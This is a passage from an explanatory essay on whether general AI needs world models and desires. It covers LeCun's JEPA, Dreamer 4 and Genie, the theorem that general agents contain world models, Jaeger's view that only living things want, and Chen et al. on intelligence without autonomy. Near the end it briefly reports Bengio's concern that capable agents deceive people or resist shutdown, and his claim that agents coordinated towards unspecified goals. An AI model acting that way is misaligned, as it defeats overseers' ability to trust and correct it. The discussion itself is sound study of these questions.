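A mistake in the predictions can also change the choice. If the world model doesn't predict the spill, the robot assigns no penalty to the shove and makes a mess, however large the penalty for spills is. LeCun's agent therefore needs imagination, in the sense of simulation, to predict what an action would lead to, and something like desire to rank the results. The ranking is a desire only in the weakest sense, a disposition to keep the table clean.

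The robot can cover the remaining 3 cm in a later round, because it carries out only the first push of its plan before checking where the cup is and planning again. Replanning also lets it correct for predictions that were slightly wrong. To find a good plan, an algorithm can calculate how a slightly softer push would change the total cost, then adjust the push. When actions are separate choices, like moves in chess, it can search through combinations of them instead.

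### Why LeCun predicts abstract states

The robot in the example predicts where the cup will be and whether there will be a spill, but not the shape of the puddle. LeCun thinks a world model should generally leave out this kind of detail. A driver has to anticipate what other cars will do, but doesn't need to know where each leaf on the roadside trees will be. A system that tried to predict every pixel of the next video frame would have to predict the leaves too.

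Uncertainty makes video hard to predict. A language model can give each token in its vocabulary a probability, but a video model can't do the same for every possible next second of video, because there are infinitely many. LeCun instead proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of what comes next.

Training uses two successive pieces of video, x and y. An encoder network turns x into a list of numbers, sx, and another encoder turns y into sy. A predictor then estimates sy from sx. Because training adjusts the encoders as well as the predictor, the encoders can leave out details of y that are hard to predict. But some uncertain details matter too much to leave out, such as whether a car approaching a fork will go left or right. The predictor therefore receives an extra variable, z, that stands for the missing information. Different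 values of z give different possible futures.

Because the encoders are allowed to discard details, they could produce the same numbers for every video, which would make the prediction always right but worthless. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), one remedy is to keep each number in the description varying from one video to another, and to make the numbers as independent of each other as possible, so that the descriptions have to contain information about what is in the video. Training also limits how much information z can hold, since otherwise z could contain the answer.

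LeCun proposes stacking several of these systems to predict over different lengths of time. Meta AI gives the example of a cook making crêpes. Nobody can predict the exact path of the cook's hand for long, but it is easy to predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them, and ladle batter into a pan. A high-level plan like this sets subgoals, and a lower level works out the movements for each.

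LeCun objects to token-by-token generation partly because it resembles Mode 1. The model commits to one token at a time instead of comparing complete sequences before it starts. He has also argued in talks that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has about a 13% chance of staying on course.

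The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Patel's example of a model that abandons a wrong approach to a maths problem contradicts the second assumption. Errors can also compound in world models, since each prediction becomes the input for the next. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists this among its persistent difficulties. LeCun's robot limits these errors by looking at the cup after each push, but a coding agent can also check the result each time it runs a program. LeCun's point about comparing alternatives is stronger, but the output format alone can't rule out that a language model could compare them in its written reasoning or inside the network.

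### From video to robots

In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, the most complete public demonstration of the JEPA idea. Meta trained it on videos with parts hidden over several frames, such as the region containing a rolling ball. According to 蒋, the network learns a compact model of how objects move by repeatedly predicting an abstract representation of the hidden part rather than its pixels.

Acting is a more demanding test than watching, because watching a ball roll doesn't teach a system what will happen if it pushes the ball. According to Transformer, a robot using V-JEPA 2 learned to move particular objects on command, including objects it hadn't seen before. This is good evidence that predicting abstract states can support action, and that what the system learned wasn't limited to familiar objects. But moving an object is a much shorter task than running a household, and the result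 doesn't show that a system trained to predict pixels would have done worse.

Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on these systems, thinks the biggest open question is how to tell whether they keep the useful information. A detail that seems irrelevant during training may turn out to matter. The positions of individual leaves, for instance, can help someone see which way the wind is blowing. Danijar Hafner, who leads the Dreamer project at Google DeepMind, also doubts that a system should compress the world so severely. His Dreamer 4 shows that a system can learn from pixels and still make its predictions in an abstract space.

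LeCun left Meta in December 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised more than $1 billion in 2026. Transformer describes the company's aim as building general world models that predict the effects of actions, including actions that aren't physical. For example, a manager who wants to launch a product in a new market has to divide that goal into steps and predict the result of each. The investment reflects what LeCun's backers expect and isn't evidence that his method can do this. Simulating actions in advance currently works only for fairly short and specific tasks, so general world models are still a long way off.

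### Learning inside a simulator

LeCun's agent uses its world model when deciding what to do, but an agent can also use one to practise beforehand. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network that had learned about the agent's environment. The Dreamer systems developed this approach further.

A network first learns from recorded experience to predict the next state and the reward. The agent's policy then picks an action in some starting state, the network predicts the result, and the cycle repeats. An algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that bring more predicted reward. Mistakes in simulation do no damage, and the agent can practise far more often than it could in reality. But if the network's predictions are wrong, the agent may learn a trick that works only in simulation.

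DeepMind's Dreamer 4, released in September 2025, learned a model of the video game *Minecraft* from many recordings of people playing, then improved by trial and error inside that model. It mined diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, including collecting materials, making tools and exploring. Every game starts in a new, randomly generated world, so memorising a route would not have been enough.

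蒋 writes that Dreamer 4 did this without any prior demonstration, but the recordings show people playing the game, so it did have human examples. The result is still strong evidence that practice in an imagined world can produce long sequences of useful actions in the actual game. However, *Minecraft* has fixed rules, and DeepMind chose the goal of getting a diamond. Hafner thinks such systems need to get better at predicting events over longer periods, since people don't plan by simulating every fraction of a second.

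Google's Genie models have a different purpose. Genie 3 generated environments, such as snowy mountains at dusk, that a user could explore for several minutes and change by making it rain. Hafner contrasts it with Dreamer 4, an agent with a world model inside it. The agent that acts in a Genie environment is a person or a separate program.

Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* quotes the company's argument that training and testing agents in more realistic environments will bring them closer to use in the physical world. This is plausible, and Dreamer 4 offers some support. The article is rightly sceptical of the connection to general intelligence. A convincing environment shows that Genie 4 can generate what a user would expect to see, but not that the real world would respond in the same way or that an agent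 trained there would succeed outside. Genie 4 also doesn't need to want anything, because the user decides where to go.

People call all of these systems world models. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that the term has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks, and that it's unclear what a world model is supposed to model. Zidan and colleagues also find that researchers use the term differently. Some mean a function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action, while others mean a general simulator that can also answer questions about cause and effect. When the term is used this broadly, the claim that general intelligence needs a world model can mean little more than that it needs something current AI doesn't have.

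### A proof that general agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, avoid this problem by defining a world model narrowly, as an approximation of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must contain such a model, in the sense that an outsider could reconstruct it from the agent's choices.

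The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. Given the same goal and history, the agent always takes the same action. A goal consists of subgoals to reach in order, and can include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in several steps or else find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of steps in it.

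Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The first, n, is the greatest depth of goal it can handle. The second, δ, is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, this one must reach it at least 72% of the time. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the reconstructed one, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

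If a transition happens half the time and an agent has δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n is 51 and about 0.0105 when n is 5,001. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, and even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 51, the error can be about 0.007, seven times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

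The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's grip has a 70% chance of holding when it tries to pick up a cup, and someone wants to find out that figure. They give the robot a goal it can reach in two ways. It can press a red button and then try to pick up the cup ten times, succeeding at most k times, or press a blue button and then succeed more than k times in ten tries. It can't influence the grip, so its only real decision is which button to press.

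When k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65%, so a good agent presses blue. When k is 7, the chance of more than seven is only about 38%, so the agent should press red. The agent switches buttons at k = 7, which reveals the correct probability of success, 7 out of 10 or 70%, without the agent having to state it. An agent with δ = 0.2 would still have to switch there, since the worse bet is more than 20% less likely to succeed at both values of k. Repeating this for every state, action and result reconstructs the whole model, and more attempts give more precise estimates.

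Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that chooses perfectly when the goal concerns only the next state, but whose choices don't depend on the probability that a given action leads to a particular state, so an observer can't learn anything about that probability from its behaviour. An agent can know which immediate action is best without knowing how likely it is to work, but for longer goals it must compare combinations of probabilities.

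Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because each one failed completely at some goals. They trained these agents on different amounts of random experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell at roughly the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The environment was small and artificial, but the experiment suggests that the result doesn't depend on a level of reliability that no real agent has.

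Real agents often can't see the whole situation, and many choose partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases, provided that δ is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could satisfy the condition by flipping a coin between the two buttons, which would reveal nothing. Cifuentes points out that, with hidden states, the theorem holds even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart, because its goals refer to the real states and it can reach them by wandering at random for as long as necessary. The result might not hold if the agent's time were limited.

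*World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the observation that general agents aren't equally good at everything. It looks for sets of goals that depend on one transition, so that good performance on those goals can be evidence of an accurate model of that part of the world. A model that is accurate only in parts is probably closer to what a practical agent would have, such as a good model of software and a poor one of kitchens.

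### What the theorem means for language models

The theorem supports LeCun's claim that a general agent has to know what its actions lead to. It also implies that an agent trained only to act will have learned a world model if it becomes general enough, even if its engineers didn't deliberately build one. This undermines a common version of Brooks's position, which holds that such training lets engineers avoid the difficulty of learning a world model.

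The theorem doesn't support the claim that language models lack a world model. It applies to any agent that meets its conditions, regardless of how the agent works or was trained. If a language model running in a loop could reach enough different multi-step goals, it would have to contain a model of its environment. If it couldn't, the theorem wouldn't settle whether it contained one. LeCun needs separate evidence that language models lack a world model, either from their behaviour or from tests of what their networks represent.

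The theorem also doesn't require an agent to imagine anything. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. A variant of Blockhead that looked up the best action for every possible goal and history in a table would pass the test with the buttons, and an outsider could reconstruct the environment from its answers, even though it never simulated anything. Whoever filled in the table would have needed to know how the environment works. In practice, no table could be large enough, which is a reason to expect capable agents to work things out as they go, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

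The theorem gives even less support to the claim that general intelligence needs desire. Its agent receives each goal from outside and pursues it, and the proof doesn't require the agent to have goals of its own. The theorem is therefore consistent with the view that general intelligence needs a world model but no desires.

Coping with unfamiliar surroundings requires more knowledge than reaching new goals in familiar ones. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt, which showed that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. For example, if a barometer always falls before a storm, an agent can plan well without knowing whether one causes the other. But if somebody tampers with the barometer, the agent needs to know that the weather won't change.

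### Choosing what to simulate

A simulator can predict the result of an action once somebody has chosen which action to simulate. With only ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, far too many to try. A person deciding how to get to the airport considers a taxi and a train without simulating impractical options such as crawling. Even having a perfect world model wouldn't explain why the person thought of those two options.

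LeCun divides this work between the actor, which proposes actions, and the configurator, which selects what matters for the task and can set subgoals. So he doesn't claim that a world model is enough by itself. But Meta AI said in 2022 that it had yet to define how to build and train the configurator, and doing so may be much of the difficulty of achieving general intelligence. A robot told to tidy a kitchen has to notice that a knife near the edge of the table matters more than a crumb before it simulates what could happen to either.

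Mitchell also argues that current AI is poor at detecting the limits of its own knowledge. A robot that has only moved open cups might predict that a cup with a lid will spill. If it could recognise that prediction as a guess, it could test the lid gently before deciding how fast to move. She thinks that whether a world model can provide this ability depends on how engineers build it, and she worries that people will use the term "world model" to cover every remaining difference between current AI and general intelligence.

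Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that making world models bigger will solve the problem. He thinks people have many models, including models of other people's minds, and switch between them according to the situation and their goals. LeCun hypothesizes that people and animals have a single adjustable model, which lets them apply what they learned in one situation to another. If Tenenbaum is right, an intelligent system must choose which model to use as well as which action to simulate. Under LeCun's hypothesis, the configurator has to make an equivalent choice by adjusting the single model.

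## The case that only living things can want anything

A robot that treats a knife near the edge of a table as more urgent than a crumb needs some standard of what matters. Sutton's agent gets this standard from a reward and LeCun's gets it from a cost module, both of which an engineer supplies. Johannes Jaeger thinks such machines therefore want nothing. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so food and poison matter to it whether or not anyone else cares, and he sees nothing comparable in an algorithm.

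Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, extend the argument to general intelligence, concluding that no system equivalent to a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can fully achieve it. That would rule out language models and any robots they control. Part of the conclusion follows from their definition, which counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence. But they also make a claim about performance, that a machine without its own goals can't find new uses for things.

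### How a cell comes to have a goal

The argument starts from self-maintenance, which biologists also call autopoiesis. A self-maintaining system continually makes and repairs its own parts. For example, a cell's metabolism produces proteins and the fats that form its membrane. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shape, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. The membrane preserves those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. Each of these processes depends on the others, and the cell dies if any of them stops for long.

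A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. But unlike a cell, which makes the enzymes that control its own chemistry, the flame doesn't make its wick.

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an organism's first goal is to go on existing, and that nobody assigned it that goal. Its other goals serve this one. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients acts on its own behalf, because without them it would fall apart. Jaeger doesn't believe the bacterium is conscious, or even that it thinks.

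Software doesn't have to do anything to persist. Someone can save a program to a disk, delete it and reload it a year later without loss, but no one can revive a mouse that has starved. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive". In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) accept that engineers can give a machine an external motivation that mimics some aspects of real motivation, but they hold that true motivation comes only from precariousness, the constant danger of ceasing to exist. Jaeger was still defending this position in July 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*.

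### New uses for an engine block

An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle in an agent's surroundings, given the agent's goals and abilities. A step is an opportunity to climb for someone who can lift their feet, and a locked door is an obstacle for someone without a key.

Roli and colleagues give the example of an engine block, which its designers meant to propel a car. It can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what people will want and what else they will have available. Nobody can deduce one use from another either. Someone who knows that the block is heavy enough to hold down papers can't infer that it has hard corners.

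A traditional planning program needs this kind of information beforehand. It could work out how to open a coconut if its programmers had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But Roli and colleagues say that the programmers, not the program, would then have made the discovery. They compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, all determined by the studs. But someone with sticky tape and a cutter can do things that no list of bricks and connections covers.

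Every object has far too many properties to examine, and the argument is that wanting something determines which ones matter. A hungry person looks for something hard and sharp because they want to get into the coconut. If nothing matters to an algorithm, all the properties of the engine block are equally relevant to it. Jaeger and colleagues call picking out what matters "relevance realization", and they think it has to happen before any reasoning can start. LeCun's configurator serves much the same purpose.

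### Machines with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio also think that motivation starts with self-preservation, but they want to build machines that have it. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they object that researchers who define intelligence as achieving goals don't say whose goals these are. Their answer relies on homeostasis, the process that keeps a body's temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. They propose building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could detect a tear or a dangerous temperature and act to protect themselves. Such a robot would have a vulnerable body to regulate, so what happened to that body could matter to the robot, and it might have some equivalent of feelings.

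This was a proposal, not a working robot. It sets a condition that a machine might meet, even one controlled by ordinary software. Jaeger's argument, by contrast, is meant to exclude algorithms altogether. He doesn't think that putting one in a robot helps, because the robot's sensors and motors come from engineers, while an organism grows its own.

Another argument for giving AI a body doesn't involve wanting. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that a system can't plan a route without knowing whether it will fit under the ceiling or whether the floor will hold it. No test of general intelligence is widely accepted, so they also think most careful researchers will be convinced only by a robot that copes with the uncontrolled real world for a long time. That robot wouldn't need to be alive or have anything at stake. Some researchers think intelligence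 doesn't require a body.

### Hunger as a calculation

Engineers already know how to make a reward depend on the state of a body. The method is called homeostatic reinforcement learning, and Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set it out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), as a theory of how animals learn. The body has a set point, which is the ideal level of something such as blood sugar. Drive is the distance from the set point, and reward is the reduction of drive. In the simplest version,

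D(H) = |H* − H| and r = D(H before) − D(H after),

where H is the current level, H* the set point, D the drive and r the reward.

Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal raises the level by 3. An agent at level 6 has a drive of 4. The meal takes it to level 9, where its drive is 1, so the reward is 4 − 1 = +3. If it eats the same meal at level 9, it ends up at 12, with a drive of 2, and the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. The same meal is good for a hungry agent and bad for one that is nearly full. AlphaZero's reward for winning, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many games it has already won.

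The agent also gains nothing by starving itself to enjoy eating. It loses 3 units of reward when it falls from level 9 to level 6, and the meal only gives those 3 back. If later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones, it ends up with less than if it hadn't starved. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with this kind of discounting, an agent that maximizes its reward also minimizes its drive over time. In their full model, the agent regulates several quantities at once, and drive can grow faster than distance from the ideal level, so a mouthful is worth more to a starving animal than to a slightly hungry one.

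Whether an agent like this has needs depends on what the level is connected to. On a laptop, the level is just a variable, so the agent imitates hunger without needing anything. If the level falls to zero, the agent gets a bad score and the program keeps running. A programmer could rename the variable "debt", or change the set point from 10 to 2, and the agent would pursue the set point just as well.

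Now suppose the variable measures the battery charge of the robot that runs the program, and the program stops when the charge reaches zero. The robot needs charge as a car needs oil, but unlike the car, it looks for charge and gets better at finding it. It still risks little, because somebody can recharge it and it will be as good as new. A soft robot has more to lose if a deep enough tear would ruin it permanently. An agent has a real need if the quantity it regulates keeps it going. The equation can't be what makes the need real, because all three agents could use the same one.

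Jaeger could reply that an engineer still chose the set point. But a mouse doesn't choose the blood sugar level at which it gets hungry either, since natural selection set that level in its ancestors. The mouse still differs in that it makes and repairs the organs that regulate its blood sugar, whereas even Man and Damasio's robot need not make or repair its own regulating parts.

### A mathematical argument against a machine will

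Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a conclusion like Jaeger's through mathematics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* they deny that machines can have a will as part of a broader argument, which Rapaport (2023) sets out step by step in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* The only way to engineer human-level intelligence, they say, is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that mathematics can't provide such models for complex systems. They also trace all mental experience and behaviour to this one system of mind and body, so a machine that couldn't reproduce the system would not have a human kind of will.

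Rapaport doesn't discuss the will, but he attacks the argument used to deny that machines can have one. He points out that saying we "cannot" model complex systems may mean that nobody currently knows how, or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning. They compare their claim with Turing's proof that no program can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, but they give no such proof. Their evidence is that known methods fail and that eminent physicists expected no better ones.

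Rapaport also denies that the model has to be perfect. People drive cars and hold conversations with an incomplete picture of the world, and they sometimes fail to understand puns. A machine within the range of human ability would therefore be generally intelligent even if it didn't copy anyone's brain exactly. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who proves that no ladder can reach the moon and concludes that nobody can get there.

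These are good objections to the claim about intelligence, but they do less to show that a machine could have a will. Rapaport says that an emulation can sometimes be the real thing, especially when the process is information handling. A simulated calculator really adds, but a simulated storm produces no rain. If desire is defined by its effects on behaviour, wanting is more like adding. On Jaeger's view, it is more like digestion, which no simulation can carry out because it involves real food. Showing that perfect emulation is unnecessary doesn't settle which view of desire is right.

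### Whether wanting depends on self-maintenance

Self-maintenance could explain how goals first arose even if it isn't what makes something a goal. Before life began, presumably nothing on Earth had goals, and natural selection favoured organisms that acted to stay alive. But animals have since acquired many goals that don't help them survive. A salmon swims upstream to spawn and then dies, and a person may want a stranger's crossword finished. Jaeger accounts for most self-sacrifice in animals by its benefits to relatives, and notes that suicide requires overcoming an innate drive to survive. Both points concern where goals came from, and neither explains why the wish to see a crossword finished, once somebody has it, counts as a desire only because that person's cells are repairing themselves.

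Jaeger's best answer is that his argument rests on an organism's present organisation, not on its history. The organism's goals are its own because that organisation produces them, moment by moment, along with everything else in it. Roli and colleagues similarly say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* points out that this is wrong about language models. A model's weights result from its training, and two models with different training will answer the same prompt differently. But the model didn't make its own weights, so Jaeger can still say that its organisation came from outside.

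This is a real difference between mice and language models, but Jaeger hasn't shown that wanting depends on it. Someone whose kidneys have failed relies on a dialysis machine to clean their blood, so they maintain themselves less than before, but they don't want things any less. Most of their body still maintains itself, though, and Jaeger's paper *The Cyborg Myth*, the subject of Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), argues that people can't seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts. Even if that is so, the reason might be that artificial parts don't work well enough, rather than that people want less as more of their parts are replaced.

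The argument is much stronger about need than about desire. Something that can't be harmed doesn't need anything, and most software can't be harmed in any obvious way. But if a desire is only a disposition to bring something about, Jaeger gives no reason why only living things can have one.

### Whether a learning system's possibilities are fixed

In one sense, an algorithm's possibilities are fixed. A language model can output only the tokens in its vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token sequences, and the developers determined all of them before training began. But the alphabet determined every possible English novel in the same sense, and the four chemical letters of DNA determined every possible genome. Roli and colleagues accept that a program can have a vast number of possible combinations. Their argument depends on the stronger claim that any use a machine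 finds for an object was already there, at least implicitly, in what its designers gave it.

They apply this to neural networks as well, arguing that a network never discovers anything outside the framework its designers set when they chose the variables in the data and the score that training improves. But choosing a score doesn't settle what a network will learn in order to improve it. Networks learn to recognise dogs from examples, even though nobody has listed all the ways a dog can look in a photograph or written down a rule that covers them. So our inability to list all the uses of an engine block doesn't show that no algorithm could find a new use.

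Roli and colleagues' most detailed example is a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it has no way to determine that these properties matter more than the block's ability to slide to the left. If the solution takes several steps, the robot also can't tell from any single step that it is getting closer. Roli and colleagues describe its eventual success as blind luck over an unknown length of time.

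The search is therefore slow but still possible. A world model would shorten it, because the robot could simulate hitting the coconut against several objects before picking one. After a success, temporal-difference learning could raise the value of the steps that led to it. The example also doesn't isolate the effect of wanting, since the robot already has the goal of opening the coconut. It lacks knowledge of hard objects and brittle shells, which a system can learn without being alive.

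Jaeger's version of the argument is that algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem is exactly defined and nothing is hidden. But these are separate conditions. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an environment as a computation that also runs the agent inside it. The agent can be a tiny part of its world and unable to see most of it, even though both are algorithms. Jaeger could answer that this world is still small in his sense, however vast, because its rules are exact. But a language model running as an agent also receives requests that nobody has defined exactly, such as "make this website look less dated". Experiments are needed to show how well it handles them.

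The step from organisms to the limits of computers is weaker still. Roli and colleagues conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable, meaning that no computer program could reproduce it. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, are open to the idea that life and thought go beyond algorithms. They agree with Jaeger that being able to model something on a computer doesn't make it a computation. A steam engine's governor, for example, keeps the speed steady through its weights and levers, without calculating anything. But they point out that mathematicians have proved that uncomputable problems exist only in mathematics. Such proofs about physics rely on infinite quantities that may not exist in nature.

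Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-producing systems but maintains, following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, that every such simulation leaves something out. Roli and colleagues compare this with Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. But they add that such statements rarely matter in practice, and that researchers can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed. If the comparison holds, a machine could fail to reproduce some of what organisms do and still be competent at nearly everything.

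### What could count against the view

Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that no observation could distinguish a real agent from a good imitation. They mention a dot of red light at the San Francisco Exploratorium that moves away whenever a visitor tries to touch it. It seems to be avoiding people, but a simple feedback mechanism controls it. They reply that their theory isn't based on such appearances, because it also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a good reason to use the theory in biology, but it isn't evidence about machines, which might have goals without being able to repair themselves.

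Researchers could test the claim about new uses by giving a robot an unfamiliar problem and a pile of objects, after agreeing on what would count as a new use. Roli and colleagues cite the way Caledonian crows solve multi-step problems as evidence that the birds improvise, so a robot that did equally well should also count as improvising. New results from AI systems in mathematics also bear on their claim that mathematical insight isn't algorithmic, although Jaeger includes long proofs among the tasks that algorithms do best.

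Roli and colleagues' comments on simulated life suggest that they might not accept an artificial system's discovery as real. In Avida, a program in which digital organisms evolve, some organisms come to exploit new sources of food. Roli and colleagues don't count this as a discovery, because the programmers had made those sources edible. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) evolved neural-network agents that had to survive in a simulated world, and reported rudimentary communication, farming and tool use. The same objection would apply, since programmers wrote that world's rules. But the objection would also rule out discoveries by bacteria, because chemistry had made sugar usable as food before any bacterium ate it.

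No behaviour could refute the claim that wanting simply is a feature of self-maintaining things, and for the same reason the claim doesn't predict that a machine will fail to open a coconut or run a company. Jaeger describes a machine that would overcome the limits he sees. It would have to build its own hardware to serve its own goals, using far more adaptable materials than engineers have now and a kind of computing that doesn't separate software from hardware. He expects general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues suggest robots made of living cells, and warn that a machine that really chose its own goals might be impossible to control.

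## The case that intelligence needs no desires of its own

Unlike Jaeger and his co-authors, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) do not count setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they accept that language models form no independent goals but conclude that the models are generally intelligent anyway, because "intelligence does not require autonomy". The four work on philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California San Diego, and published the comment in *Nature* in February. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes parts of it and includes replies from several philosophers.

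### The same evidence for people and machines

The comment uses the familiar task-based definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can and does well in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It treats any exact threshold as arbitrary and relies on clear cases: people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. People recognise intelligence in each other from conversation and from the problems they solve, without looking inside anyone's head, and the comment proposes judging machines on the same evidence.

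Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of that evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, questioners judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. The middle level includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top level is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the middle level, and they don't require the top level because very few people reach it.

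They also deny that slow learning counts against a system's intelligence. A chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who reached it in one year. Chollet would agree that they play equally well but still call the faster learner more intelligent.

### An oracle and Stephen Hawking

The comment argues briefly that intelligence does not require autonomy. The authors note that even a coding agent typically starts work only when a user gives it a task, though it can then draft features and fix bugs without help. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Anyone who met such an oracle would presumably call it intelligent, even if it never raised a subject itself. The authors suggest that people confuse intelligence with autonomy because humans have both. They think autonomy matters for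 moral responsibility, not for intelligence.

They use similar cases to argue that intelligence doesn't need a body. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Being unable to move didn't make the physicist Stephen Hawking less intelligent, though he interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Hawking is a good example of intelligence without movement, but he chose which problems to work on and wanted to solve them. The alien may want things too. Only the oracle bears on desire, and the example assumes that its answers are accurate. If someone asks it what causes a disease that appeared last week, either it somehow already knows or somebody has to decide which patients to examine and which tests to run. The example makes it plausible that giving good answers is enough for intelligence, but it doesn't show how a system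 could come to have good answers without some way of deciding what to find out.

Daniel Story, a philosopher replying on Daily Nous, points out that the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it biased to expect motor skills. Their definition raises the same problem for autonomy. People use their minds to decide which question is worth a year's research, and if that counts as a cognitive task, the oracle can't do every cognitive task that people can. The authors can reply that they require only "almost all" such tasks, but then they need a reason for leaving this one out.

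### Whose goals, and whether anyone feels them

"Intelligence doesn't need desires" can mean that it needs no goals at all. Sutton denies this because he thinks no answer counts as right without a goal. Forecasting is a counterexample. A forecast of a 90% chance of rain is good if it nearly always rains after such forecasts, whatever the forecaster wants.

It can also mean that an intelligent system needs goals, which may be someone else's. Suppose an employer tells his butler to arrange a dinner for eight. The butler doesn't care about the guests and would never have thought of inviting them. When the fishmonger has no sole, he decides to serve lamb and then has to find a different wine. He keeps forming new goals, all of which serve the one he was given. McCarthy's definition of intelligence allows goals to come from someone else, and Legg and Hutter's formula and the theorem about world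 models assume that they do. A real butler has desires of his own, such as wanting his wages, but he shows that someone can work intelligently towards a goal without caring about it for its own sake.

The claim can also mean that intelligence needs goals but no feelings. A chess program chooses every move to try to win, and it isn't disappointed when it loses. Jaeger would say the goal belongs to its programmers, but even if he is right, the program plays chess equally well.

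These claims need different evidence. The oracle supports the idea that intelligence needs no goals at all, but a coding agent is much more like the butler. Chen and colleagues write that language models form no *independent* goals, which leaves open whether the models have goals that somebody gave them.

### A scientist with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build something close to the oracle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. Bengio and his colleagues proposed it for safety, because they fear that very capable agents would deceive people or resist being switched off. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that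 agents had already coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. If Scientist AI worked, it would also be an example of a highly intelligent system with no goals.

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of three things, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but unable to move, and so have no way of acting. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning. A network trained only to give accurate probabilities for what is in a photograph has no preference in this sense, but it would have one if its developers artificially gave one kind of object twice as much weight.

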